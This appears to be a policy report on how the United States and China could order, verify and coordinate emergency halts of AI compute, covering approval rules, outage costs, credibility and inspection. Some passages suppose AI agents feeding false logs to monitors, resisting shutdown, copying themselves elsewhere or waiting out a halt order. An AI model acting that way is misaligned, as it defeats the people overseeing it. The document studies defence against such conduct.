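Requiring two deciders to approve an emergency compute halt reduces wrong halts but increases missed emergencies, while letting either one order a halt does the opposite. Suppose each decider wrongly orders a halt in 5% of false alarms and misses 20% of real emergencies, independently of the other. If both must approve, the chance of a wrong halt in a false alarm falls to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), but the chance of missing a real emergency rises to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If either can order a halt, the chance of missing a real emergency falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but the chance of a wrong halt in a false alarm rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

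Sah and Stiglitz later studied committees in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988). If each member has the same error rates as a single decider, a committee of three that acts on two votes makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the single decider.

| Who can order a halt | Wrong halts after false alarms | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 5% | 20% |
| Two deciders, both must approve | 0.25% | 36% |
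| Two deciders, either is enough | 9.75% | 4% |
| Any two of three deciders | 0.7% | 10.4% |

Letting either of two deciders order a halt gives a different result from requiring both to approve only when they disagree. With these error rates, they disagree in 32% of real emergencies and 9.5% of false alarms. If real emergencies and false alarms are equally common, the either-one rule is better unless a wrong halt does more than about three times as much harm as a missed emergency. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, the either-one rule is better only if a missed emergency does more than about 29 times as much harm as a wrong halt. With so few real alarms, the either-one rule would produce almost ten wrong halts for every real emergency, while joint approval would produce about one for every four.

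A lone decider is never the best choice in this example. Requiring a second person's approval lowers the rate of wrong halts by 4.75 points, but it also lowers the share of real emergencies caught by 16 points. Adding a second person who can order a halt alone raises both by the same amounts, so whenever one of these changes does harm, the other helps. A government that gave the power to one minister would therefore do better to add a second person, as long as that person's judgment was independent and quick.

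China's approval chain resembles a hierarchy. American companies resemble a polyarchy only when any one of them could stop the agent. If an agent uses a model that Anthropic serves from Amazon's machines, either company can stop it, and the chance that both miss the danger is 4%. If copies are running separately at Amazon and Google, both companies have to stop them. The chance that some copy keeps running is then 36%, and the chance that at least one company halts after a false alarm is 9.75%. A single order to both would lower these chances to 20% and 5%. In theory, an agent running at several companies is therefore the strongest case for central power.

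The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that deciders make mistakes independently. Suppose each decider misses 20% of real emergencies, and 15 of those 20 percentage points come from false logs that the agent feeds to everyone. Even if either decider could order a shutdown alone, the two would still miss about 15% of real emergencies, nearly four times the figure in the table. A provincial official who signs whatever Beijing seems to want adds no independent check, and two companies that buy the same monitoring software will probably miss the same emergencies.

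Sah and Stiglitz show that members of a polyarchy demand stronger evidence than members of a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck their decisions and because others may already have rejected the projects that reach them. Similarly, an official who could halt a cloud region alone would wait for stronger evidence than one who needed a second signature. If officials who could act alone each became strict enough to make only 2% wrong halts, joint approvers each relaxed to 15%, and their errors followed a bell curve, the two arrangements would have similar error rates. Letting either official act would produce about 4% wrong halts and 11% misses, compared with 2% and 14% for joint approval.

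The model also leaves out time. If two officials must approve a shutdown in sequence, the decision takes as long as both of their reviews combined, but if either can approve it alone, it takes only as long as the faster review. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that members of a polyarchy do not need to tell each other what they have rejected, which would matter if an agent had broken into the officials' communications.

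### What a wrong halt costs

The harm from a mistaken halt depends mostly on how much it shuts down. Accidental outages give some idea of how large that harm could be. An Amazon failure in October 2025 lasted several hours and interrupted financial services, health services and transport as far away as India and New Zealand, according to *We Need to Talk About Cloud Resilience* (Howell, 2025).

A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with health care and banking hit hardest. Researchers later detected network disruptions at 759 American hospitals, about a third of those they could observe. Some hospitals postponed operations. A bank whose systems stop midday may also not know which payments went through.

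In both cases engineers could begin repairs at once, but during a halt they would have to wait for permission. Restarting may also take much longer than stopping. A fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 led officials to shut down more than 600 public systems, including postal banking. The fire directly damaged fewer than 100 of them, yet roughly half of all the systems shut down were still offline three weeks later.

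Government involvement could lengthen an outage. A Carnegie Endowment paper found no precedent for a government taking over a cloud provider, and warned that officials unfamiliar with a provider's systems might mismanage the recovery. It is also uncertain which agency would intervene and how the intervention would end. The warning applies more to the restart than to the halt, because the paper is about repairing a cloud after a major incident and because switching machines off takes less skill than restoring a hospital's records in the right order.

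Customers may have little say in a shutdown. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or a company's own technology chief should be able to stop AI embedded in the company's software. A hospital might not even know that its scheduling program relied on the model that officials had halted.

These costs affect who should hold the power. Suppose again that one alarm in a hundred is real. If wrongly suspending one cloud account costs $1 million, letting either of two deciders act is better once a missed emergency would cost more than about $29 million. An agent robbing banks could easily do more damage than that. If a wrong national halt costs as much as the CrowdStrike failure, the threshold rises to about $160 billion. It therefore makes sense to let many people order a narrow measure and to require several approvals for a broad one.

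### Mixed designs

A government can centralise the right to order a halt without centralising the ability to carry it out. China already does this with private clouds such as Alibaba's. Its cybersecurity law also roughly follows the rule that broader measures need higher approval, since a regional network cut needs the State Council's approval but an order to one operator does not. In the United States, the ability to carry out a halt is also dispersed, but there is no central right to order one.

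California has the most detailed American proposal. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that a state study proposes giving developers the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. The state could issue a binding order if the company failed or refused and the danger was grave, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The order would stay in force during a court challenge. Serious incidents would have to be reported within 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe was imminent.

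Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law. Even according to the study, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. A state law would also do little about a cluster in Texas whose owner does no business in California.

An automatic expiry date would limit the damage from a mistaken order. A 2021 Australian law lets the home affairs minister authorise the country's signals intelligence agency to intervene in a company's systems during a serious cyberattack. The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree, the company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the attack, and the authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no limit on how long an order may last. However, an AI agent could wait for a fixed limit to expire. Officials could instead be required to renew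 the order every few days with stronger evidence each time, so that a weak suspicion would justify only a brief shutdown.

Rehearsals would show whether the people on the list answer their phones. The Carnegie Endowment recommends joint exercises for governments, cloud providers and their business customers. It also wants them to agree beforehand on how severe a disaster must be to trigger an intervention, how to end the intervention and who pays for the damage. Agreeing on who pays would matter to a hospital, because the AI Kill Switch Act offers no compensation for a mistaken order. Even a rehearsal on a few servers could reveal problems like the one in Microsoft's November outage, when traffic from failed machines overloaded the rest.

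If a court reviews a shutdown order after it takes effect, the halt can begin at once and the company still gets a hearing. This works only if the court has a standard to apply. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a trusted process for evaluating dangerous models nor proportionate remedies. A judge might therefore have little to review beyond an official's opinion.

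| Part of a mixed design | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One office can order a broad halt | Yes, under general emergency and cybersecurity laws | No, though a bill would allow orders to the largest AI companies |
| Operators carry out the order | Yes | Yes, but mostly at their own discretion |
| Orders expire | No fixed limit, but officials must end emergency measures once the danger is under control | 15 days for orders in a grid emergency, none in the AI Kill Switch Act |
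| Rehearsals | The law calls for emergency drills, but none for an AI halt is public | Exercises on sharing information about AI incidents |
| Court review afterwards | Weak | Strong, and a court may also suspend an order early |

The United States could fill its largest gap by passing a law, although a divided government makes that difficult. China's largest gaps are in independent review and honest reporting from lower levels, and a new rule alone probably would not close them. Its one-hour deadline for reporting serious cyber incidents at critical facilities resembles the disease-reporting system it built after SARS. In December 2019, Wuhan's hospitals could report directly to Beijing through that system, but local officials decided what was reported.

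## What makes a promised halt believable

If China promised to halt a group of data centers whenever the United States halted its own, American officials would have to judge whether China could do it, whether it would, and whether they could tell if it had. Chinese officials would face the same questions about an American promise. Beijing's ownership of the grid and the carriers helps show that China could carry out a halt, but does little to show that it would. State ownership may also make a halt harder to verify, because China has no independent utility or carrier that could contradict an official announcement.

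### Unable or unwilling

Putnam (1988) distinguished two ways a government can break an agreement. In a voluntary defection, it breaks its word because it expects to gain. In an involuntary defection, it means to keep its word but cannot get the agreement carried out at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of calculating customs duty that protected some domestic producers, but Congress refused to approve the change.

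A simple reading is that if Washington broke a promised halt, it would be because it couldn't carry it out, while Beijing would be choosing not to. Putnam's argument supports the American half of this reading, since he thought the separation of powers made involuntary defection more likely and other governments warier of dealing with the United States. A president who promised a halt today would depend on companies he has no clear legal power to command, whereas Alibaba could hardly refuse Beijing.

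The United States has failed to keep international commitments both involuntarily and by choice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave it until 2012 to destroy its stockpile, but it finished in July 2023. Part of the delay was involuntary, because residents near depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to incinerators and Congress made the Army look for alternatives. But in May 2018 President Trump left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and neither Congress nor a court made him do so. China was a party to that agreement, so its officials saw this firsthand.

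China's promises and orders have also failed for different reasons. In September 2015 Xi Jinping said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, but it later put missiles there, presumably by choice. China's domestic ban on cryptocurrency mining shows inability, since Beijing wanted the mines shut but more than half of the mining may still have been running eight months later. The 2020 trade agreement is harder to classify. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American exports over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate, but it bought less than 60% of the total commitment. The pandemic and the grounding of a Boeing airliner both reduced its purchases, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall was deliberate.

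Putnam warns that a negotiator may disguise a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. Private ownership makes this easier for Washington, which could blame Amazon's lawyers for a delay that suited it. Putnam also notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to plead domestic pressure, and state ownership can make Beijing's honest failures look like cheating. If a city government hid a working cluster from Beijing, Washington would probably conclude that Beijing had ordered it.

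One way to make a promised halt more believable is to promise less. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter pledged to let American oil prices rise to the world level, a policy that was unpopular in Congress. His team persuaded the Germans that it was politically impossible to lift price controls immediately but possible to do so by 1981. Germany and Japan carried out their side of the deal more than six months before Carter acted on his, and he kept the pledge. Carter said afterwards that each leader had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver". Washington might similarly promise to halt compute only at a few hyperscalers that had already agreed to take part. Beijing might promise a halt at the carriers and the largest private clouds, and say openly that it cannot promise one for smuggled chips.

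### Signals that cost something

Any government can promise a halt, so to be believed, a sincere government has to do something that an insincere one would avoid. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by spending resources in advance, as when they mobilise troops, or they can tie their own hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. A public commitment ties leaders' hands if people at home will punish them for breaking it, which political scientists call an audience cost.

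For a halt, sinking costs might mean fitting remotely operated breakers at every large AI site and rehearsing their use. That would make a country better able to carry out a halt, whatever its intentions. It would be a weaker signal of intentions from China, because Beijing might want such switches anyway to control unrest. Giving Washington a list of China's large AI sites would be more convincing, since Beijing normally guards such information. In the United States, a president who spent months getting a halt law through a divided government would have made a political sacrifice that an insincere one would probably avoid.

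Tying hands requires somebody who can punish the leader for breaking a promise. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many autocracies have such people, though many researchers had assumed that only democracies reliably did. In a single-party state, senior officials can remove a leader who does not personally control their careers and the security services, as Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Outsiders must also be able to see that the leader could be removed.

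Weeks compared how countries responded to threats from different kinds of governments in military disputes between 1946 and 1999, on the theory that a country is less likely to resist a threat it believes. After adjusting for factors such as relative power, she found that targets responded militarily to about 27% of threats from democracies and about the same share from single-party states. The figure was 48% for personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the police and appointments.

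Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the data sets researchers commonly used contained few successful threats by democracies, and they judged the evidence that democracies make more credible threats surprisingly weak. Weeks used one of those data sets, which also weakens her finding that single-party states match democracies. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, nobody had directly tested whether audience costs vary with regime type, because researchers could not measure those costs separately.

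A later review, *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020), accepts that autocrats can sometimes choose to become as constrained as democratic leaders. But it argues that democratic leaders start out more constrained, while autocrats have to seek out constraints, which is harder and riskier. China may also fit Weeks's category of single-party states less well than it once did. Xi had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and has dismissed many senior officials and generals. If few people could remove him, a public promise would bind him less.

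All this research concerns threats of force. A promise to halt compute is different because American voters might punish a president more for a halt that shut down their bank than for breaking a promise to Beijing. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* finds that democratic leaders' ability to create audience costs, the domestic political penalties for breaking a public commitment, depends on protections for a free press. But newspapers would report the harm from a halt as freely as the broken promise. A binding law with penalties for companies therefore looks like a better way to commit the United States to a halt than a presidential speech.

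### How sure a partner has to be

No government can be certain that the other will halt, so it needs to know how much certainty is enough. Suppose a state gains B if both halt, because the agent stops, and loses L if it halts alone, because it bears the cost and the agent survives in the other country. If it keeps running, it gains and loses nothing by comparison. Let p be the probability that the partner halts. Halting is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

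p > L / (B + L).

If B is 4 and L is 1, the state should halt whenever p exceeds 0.2. If B is 1 and L is 4, it should halt only when p exceeds 0.8. Halting an agent that is attacking hospitals in both countries belongs to the first case, so it makes sense even with a rather unreliable partner. A precautionary halt of every large training run on ambiguous evidence is closer to the second.

The partner will halt only if it is both able and willing. If China were 90% likely to be able to halt and, when able, 80% likely to be willing, the chance that it halted would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the United States were 80% likely to be able and, when able, 90% likely to be willing, the chance would also be 0.72. These invented numbers fit the simple reading, in which China is more able to halt and the United States more willing. A chance of 0.72 meets a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.8.

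The two shortfalls need different repairs. Making China perfectly able to halt would raise its chance of halting only from 0.72 to 0.8, which meets the higher threshold but does not pass it. With ability at 0.9, its willingness would have to rise above 0.89 to pass. Beijing would therefore gain most from costly signals and from a promise that served its own interests. Better intentions in Washington would help just as little as greater ability in Beijing. The American side would need to raise its ability above 0.89 through laws, contact lists and drills.

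Small doubts can also reinforce each other. Suppose both governments face the threshold of 0.8 and each privately estimates a 0.72 probability that the other will halt. Neither halts, although each was more likely than not to have kept its promise. Each can then cite the other's failure to halt as proof that it was right to doubt.

The formula assumes that a state gains nothing by continuing to run while its partner halts. A government that expected to gain F that way, perhaps by taking customers, would need p to exceed L / (B − F + L). With B at 4, L at 1 and F at 2, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. If F were larger than B, no degree of trust would be enough, and the governments would face the same problem as rival cloud companies that each lose less by staying open.

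Quick verification lowers the threshold because it limits how long a state halts alone. Suppose B is 1, and a state that halted alone for a full day would lose 4, spread evenly over the day. A government that could see within three hours that its partner was still running would restart after losing only 0.5, so its threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.33. The true improvement would be smaller, because much of the loss to customers comes at the start and restarting takes time. Even so, checking within hours could help a joint halt as much as years of better relations.

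### Seeing a halt from outside

Much of the research on AI verification deals with a harder problem than verifying a halt. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was not secretly training a large model. They think it would probably be difficult to classify what chips are doing from signs such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. It is simpler to tell whether a large AI site is running at all, because it turns hundreds of megawatts of electricity into heat, which stops when the power is cut.

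| Kind of halt | What a foreign government could see | What it would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut to a site | The site cools, unless on-site power takes over | Electricity meter and generator readings |
| Network isolation | Services hosted there stop answering | A monitor on every outside connection |
| Suspension of one cloud account | Almost nothing | The provider's records, or an inspector |

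Companies already sell images that might help verify a halt. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* describes satellite images with 3.5-meter resolution that the company says can reveal when a site starts operating. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu photographed a large American bitcoin mine and said the heat showed which parts were active and which were dormant. SynMax, which flies drones with thermal cameras, says in *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) that satellite images show a site's footprint but not whether it is drawing power. Its drone found a 100-megawatt hall in Oklahoma running at least two weeks before the reported start date.

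Both companies are promoting their own method, and they probably disagree partly because one uses ordinary satellite images and the other thermal ones. SatVu claims that its monitoring works in any weather, though infrared cameras cannot normally see through thick cloud. Neither account covers a sudden shutdown, which a satellite would detect only on its next pass under clear skies. Drones would be quicker, but an American company could not fly one over a data center in Guizhou, while Beijing could buy a commercial report on a data center in Oklahoma.

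Outsiders can learn a lot about American sites before a halt. Epoch AI combines satellite pictures of cooling equipment with building permits and drone footage. Its *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. It lists Google DeepMind as the user, but only as speculation. Such a record gives a foreign government a baseline for comparison after a halt, but it doesn't identify whose program was running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly treats these images as one complement to other checks.

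The American press adds details that satellites miss. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reported that generators were running without permits at a site in Vineland, New Jersey, and its reporters took their findings to federal regulators. A Chinese official reading the article would learn that cutting the grid supply there might not stop the chips. Listed American companies must also disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of judging it material. Alibaba and the Chinese carriers publish filings too, but a Chinese newspaper would find it hard to contradict the government about a halt.

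Operators' statements are the fastest evidence and the easiest to fake. Washington could make a statement more useful by asking for details it can check against satellite images, such as the minute each building lost power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a cluster and the outside world to check what work the cluster does. If a site stayed on but was disconnected, such a monitor could presumably also confirm that nothing was passing through the link.

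A government might halt every declared site while a hidden one kept running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden clusters through equipment suppliers' records, infrared images and inspections of suspicious buildings, and checking new data centers for secret rooms during construction. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, since a secret building may be hard to find. They also think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to work. However, a Chinese engineer who reported a hidden cluster to Washington would take a far greater risk than an American who told a newspaper about one.

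### Inspectors at private plants

Somebody has to look inside the company to confirm that a provider has suspended one account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but it takes many people and cannot be continuous. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. Private ownership makes inspection awkward, but two older treaties show that it is possible.

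The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for as long as 13 years. The Americans watched a state missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia. The Soviets watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile and belonged to Hercules, a private company with outside shareholders. The inspectors could check vehicles leaving the gate that were large enough to carry a banned missile, and did not need to roam the factory.

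With a similar post at a data center, inspectors could monitor the electricity meter and the network cables without reading customers' data. But Hercules relied partly on Pentagon contracts, so it had a strong reason to cooperate, and both governments had agreed on a single gate to watch. A cloud company has many sites, and it suspends accounts in software, which inspectors at a gate could not see.

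The Chemical Weapons Convention covers many private companies, including makers of ordinary products such as pesticides and dyes. International inspectors have visited thousands of industrial sites, including some in China and the United States. If an American owner refuses an inspection, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. But Congress didn't pass the law that allows this until about 18 months after the treaty took effect in 1997, and inspectors didn't visit a private American plant under the treaty until 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, so the United States could still choose not to comply.

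Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention normally give private plants two to five days' notice, which is far too long to verify an emergency halt. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A joint halt would therefore need people or cameras in place beforehand. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

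Setting up a similar inspection system for AI could take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. The paper argues that a body excluding China is more likely at first, because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger over chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Amazon would also fear espionage by Chinese inspectors, as Alibaba would by American ones.

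### The sceptics' case

Some analysts think that no inspection scheme would make a Chinese promise worth having. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why Beijing would want a treaty. The first is that American companies would obey it because American courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so rules meant to slow everyone would help it catch up if it cheated.

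Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government. An inspector can count missiles, but an AI model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They note that Washington already struggles to enforce its own export rules, citing a case in which Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting where servers containing Nvidia chips were going. According to a note in the article, an AI model wrote most of the part that contains this argument. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and a poor Soviet record. They want Washington to deny China chips and tools without seeking China's agreement.

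The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian drug maker and employed tens of thousands of people. Moscow did not admit to the program until 1992. The state owned the laboratories, the factories and the newspapers, so there were no outside shareholders or competitors to ask questions. Chinese state data centers could hide work in much the same way.

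These objections are stronger against a long treaty than against an emergency halt. A government that cheats on a slowdown of several years may gain a lasting lead, but one that cheats on a six-hour halt gains six hours and may leave an agent loose on its own networks. The advantage from cheating grows if the halt lasts for weeks, and Beijing might then suspect Washington of cheating too.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about legal briefs and phishing concerns what a running model is doing, so it doesn't apply to a halt that cuts the power, where the only question is whether the machines are on. The Versailles precedent is also less worrying here. Punishing Germany would have taken money and perhaps a war, whereas a government that found its partner still running could switch its own data centers back on. It would want to do that anyway if halting alone did it more harm than good.

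The claim that American companies would obey a halt assumes that an agreement would become American law. An understanding reached over the incident channel would place no legal duty on Amazon or Microsoft, so Beijing would have its own reasons to doubt that the United States would comply.

People who trust inspection and people who doubt it can both cite the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection by 1991. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and left the treaty in 2019. The permanent inspection posts at Votkinsk and Magna had closed in 2001, but the American post at Votkinsk would probably not have caught the violation anyway, because a different Russian company made the missile. Inspection worked at the sites it covered, but it would do little to verify a halt if a computing cluster were missing from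 the list of sites.

The sceptics' argument is strongest when applied to the narrowest measures, such as suspending one account, because Washington would have to trust Alibaba's records. Two governments that distrusted each other might therefore shut down far more than the emergency required, because the other side could see a larger shutdown.

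## What US-China crisis communication has delivered

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication line for AI incidents, but by early December neither had announced when it would open. Neither government has publicly promised to halt any AI compute. Beijing has a record of leaving older crisis lines unanswered in the first hours of a crisis, when a halt would matter most.

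### Two earlier tests

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane, with 24 people aboard, landed without permission at a military airfield on the island. The two presidents had a direct telephone line, set up in 1998, but American diplomats in Beijing still spent about twelve hours trying to reach officials before anyone at the foreign ministry would discuss the collision.

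Washington said the fighter had flown dangerously close to the EP-3 and hit it, while Beijing said the EP-3 had swerved into the fighter. China released the crew after eleven days, once the American ambassador had signed a letter saying Washington was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. Beijing presented the letter as an apology, but American officials insisted it wasn't one.

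In February 2023 an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Immediately afterward, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defense ministry said that by shooting down the balloon, Washington had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' defense ministers did not talk by telephone or video until April 2024.

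Crisis lines between the two countries have sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, who took both calls, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. But neither call followed a public clash. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese hospitals, the situation would be more like the 2023 balloon incident, because Chinese officials would be angry and under pressure to show it.

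Beijing said the balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, and Washington called it a surveillance craft. A government that called to say an AI attack was an accident at a civilian company would face the same disbelief. State ownership would probably make the claim harder to believe, because an agent attacking from China Telecom's servers would look more like an act of the Chinese government than one attacking from Alibaba's. OpenAI's account of the July attack on Hugging Face was easier to check, because Hugging Face had published its own account and outside investigators had seen some of the records.

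### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold talks on the dangers of AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was quickly disappointed. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

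Participants explain this differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they found loss of control abstract, because Chinese policy focused on using AI in industry while American companies were racing to match human abilities in general. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in the race as it claimed. He attributes its position to a shortage of compute. The newspaper adds that Beijing has won concessions in other negotiations by claiming to be behind.

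Changes in Chinese policy since Geneva fit Sullivan's explanation slightly better. China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025 and the prevention of loss of control to its AI safety framework that September. Officials who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to include it in their own guidance. However, neither document set China back in the race, so Remler could also be right.

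The Geneva meeting had no follow-up under Biden, but he and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". It shows that the two governments can agree on a statement about AI, but the statement came with no inspections, did not describe what human control requires, and concerned a decision that neither government was likely to give to a machine anyway.

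Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but that it didn't seem particularly interested. According to the newspaper, officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments quietly explored an emergency channel. A senior American official said its form was "yet to be determined". According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Reuters reported in July that the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term would be in September.

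### The September agreement

That first dialogue took place during a round of trade talks in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced it as part of the trade consultations. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two teams.

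Each government published a list of results after the summit of 23–25 September. The lists agree in substance but differ in wording. The American column below follows the White House fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese column follows Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

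| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and his officials use the term for AI in general, so the difference in wording is probably harmless. But an American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing break-in by an ordinary AI agent could claim that it was an "AI incident" and not an "SI incident".

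Xinhua also reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This military channel would be separate from the one for AI incidents. If an AI agent attacked a military network, the incident might fall under both, and someone would have to decide which channel to use.

The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that this was because time had been very short, and that the two sides meant to take up specifics in November. The account thought they should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share,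 and what should happen to a party that fails to report.

### November in Shenzhen

Bessent described the plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

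Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Washington's new rule on renting chips abroad took effect. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions that week, but the meeting was still warm. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

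The most definite result came after the talks, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. Rediff (2026) set this beside Xinhua's more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

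Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But it is much weaker evidence of a commitment, because only one side has described it, and only orally. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Because the arrangement concerns weapons, it would not oblige anyone to stop an AI agent on a rented server.

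### After Shenzhen

聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, again under the trade talks. No other report has confirmed the date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin only that the round was set for November, and argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have published an account of the round by early December.

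Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Sky News Arabia reports that, ahead of the meeting, American agencies warned companies that their assets could be seized under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of distorting the country's business climate. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

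Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor, wants the group to agree on an AI safety pact at its Manchester summit in November 2027. According to the Greek site Enikos, Politico's sources expect him to avoid any substantial step in Miami and begin private talks instead. He would need both Washington and Beijing to approve the pact, and few people know what it would contain. Even if he succeeds, the pact will come too late for any emergency in the next year.

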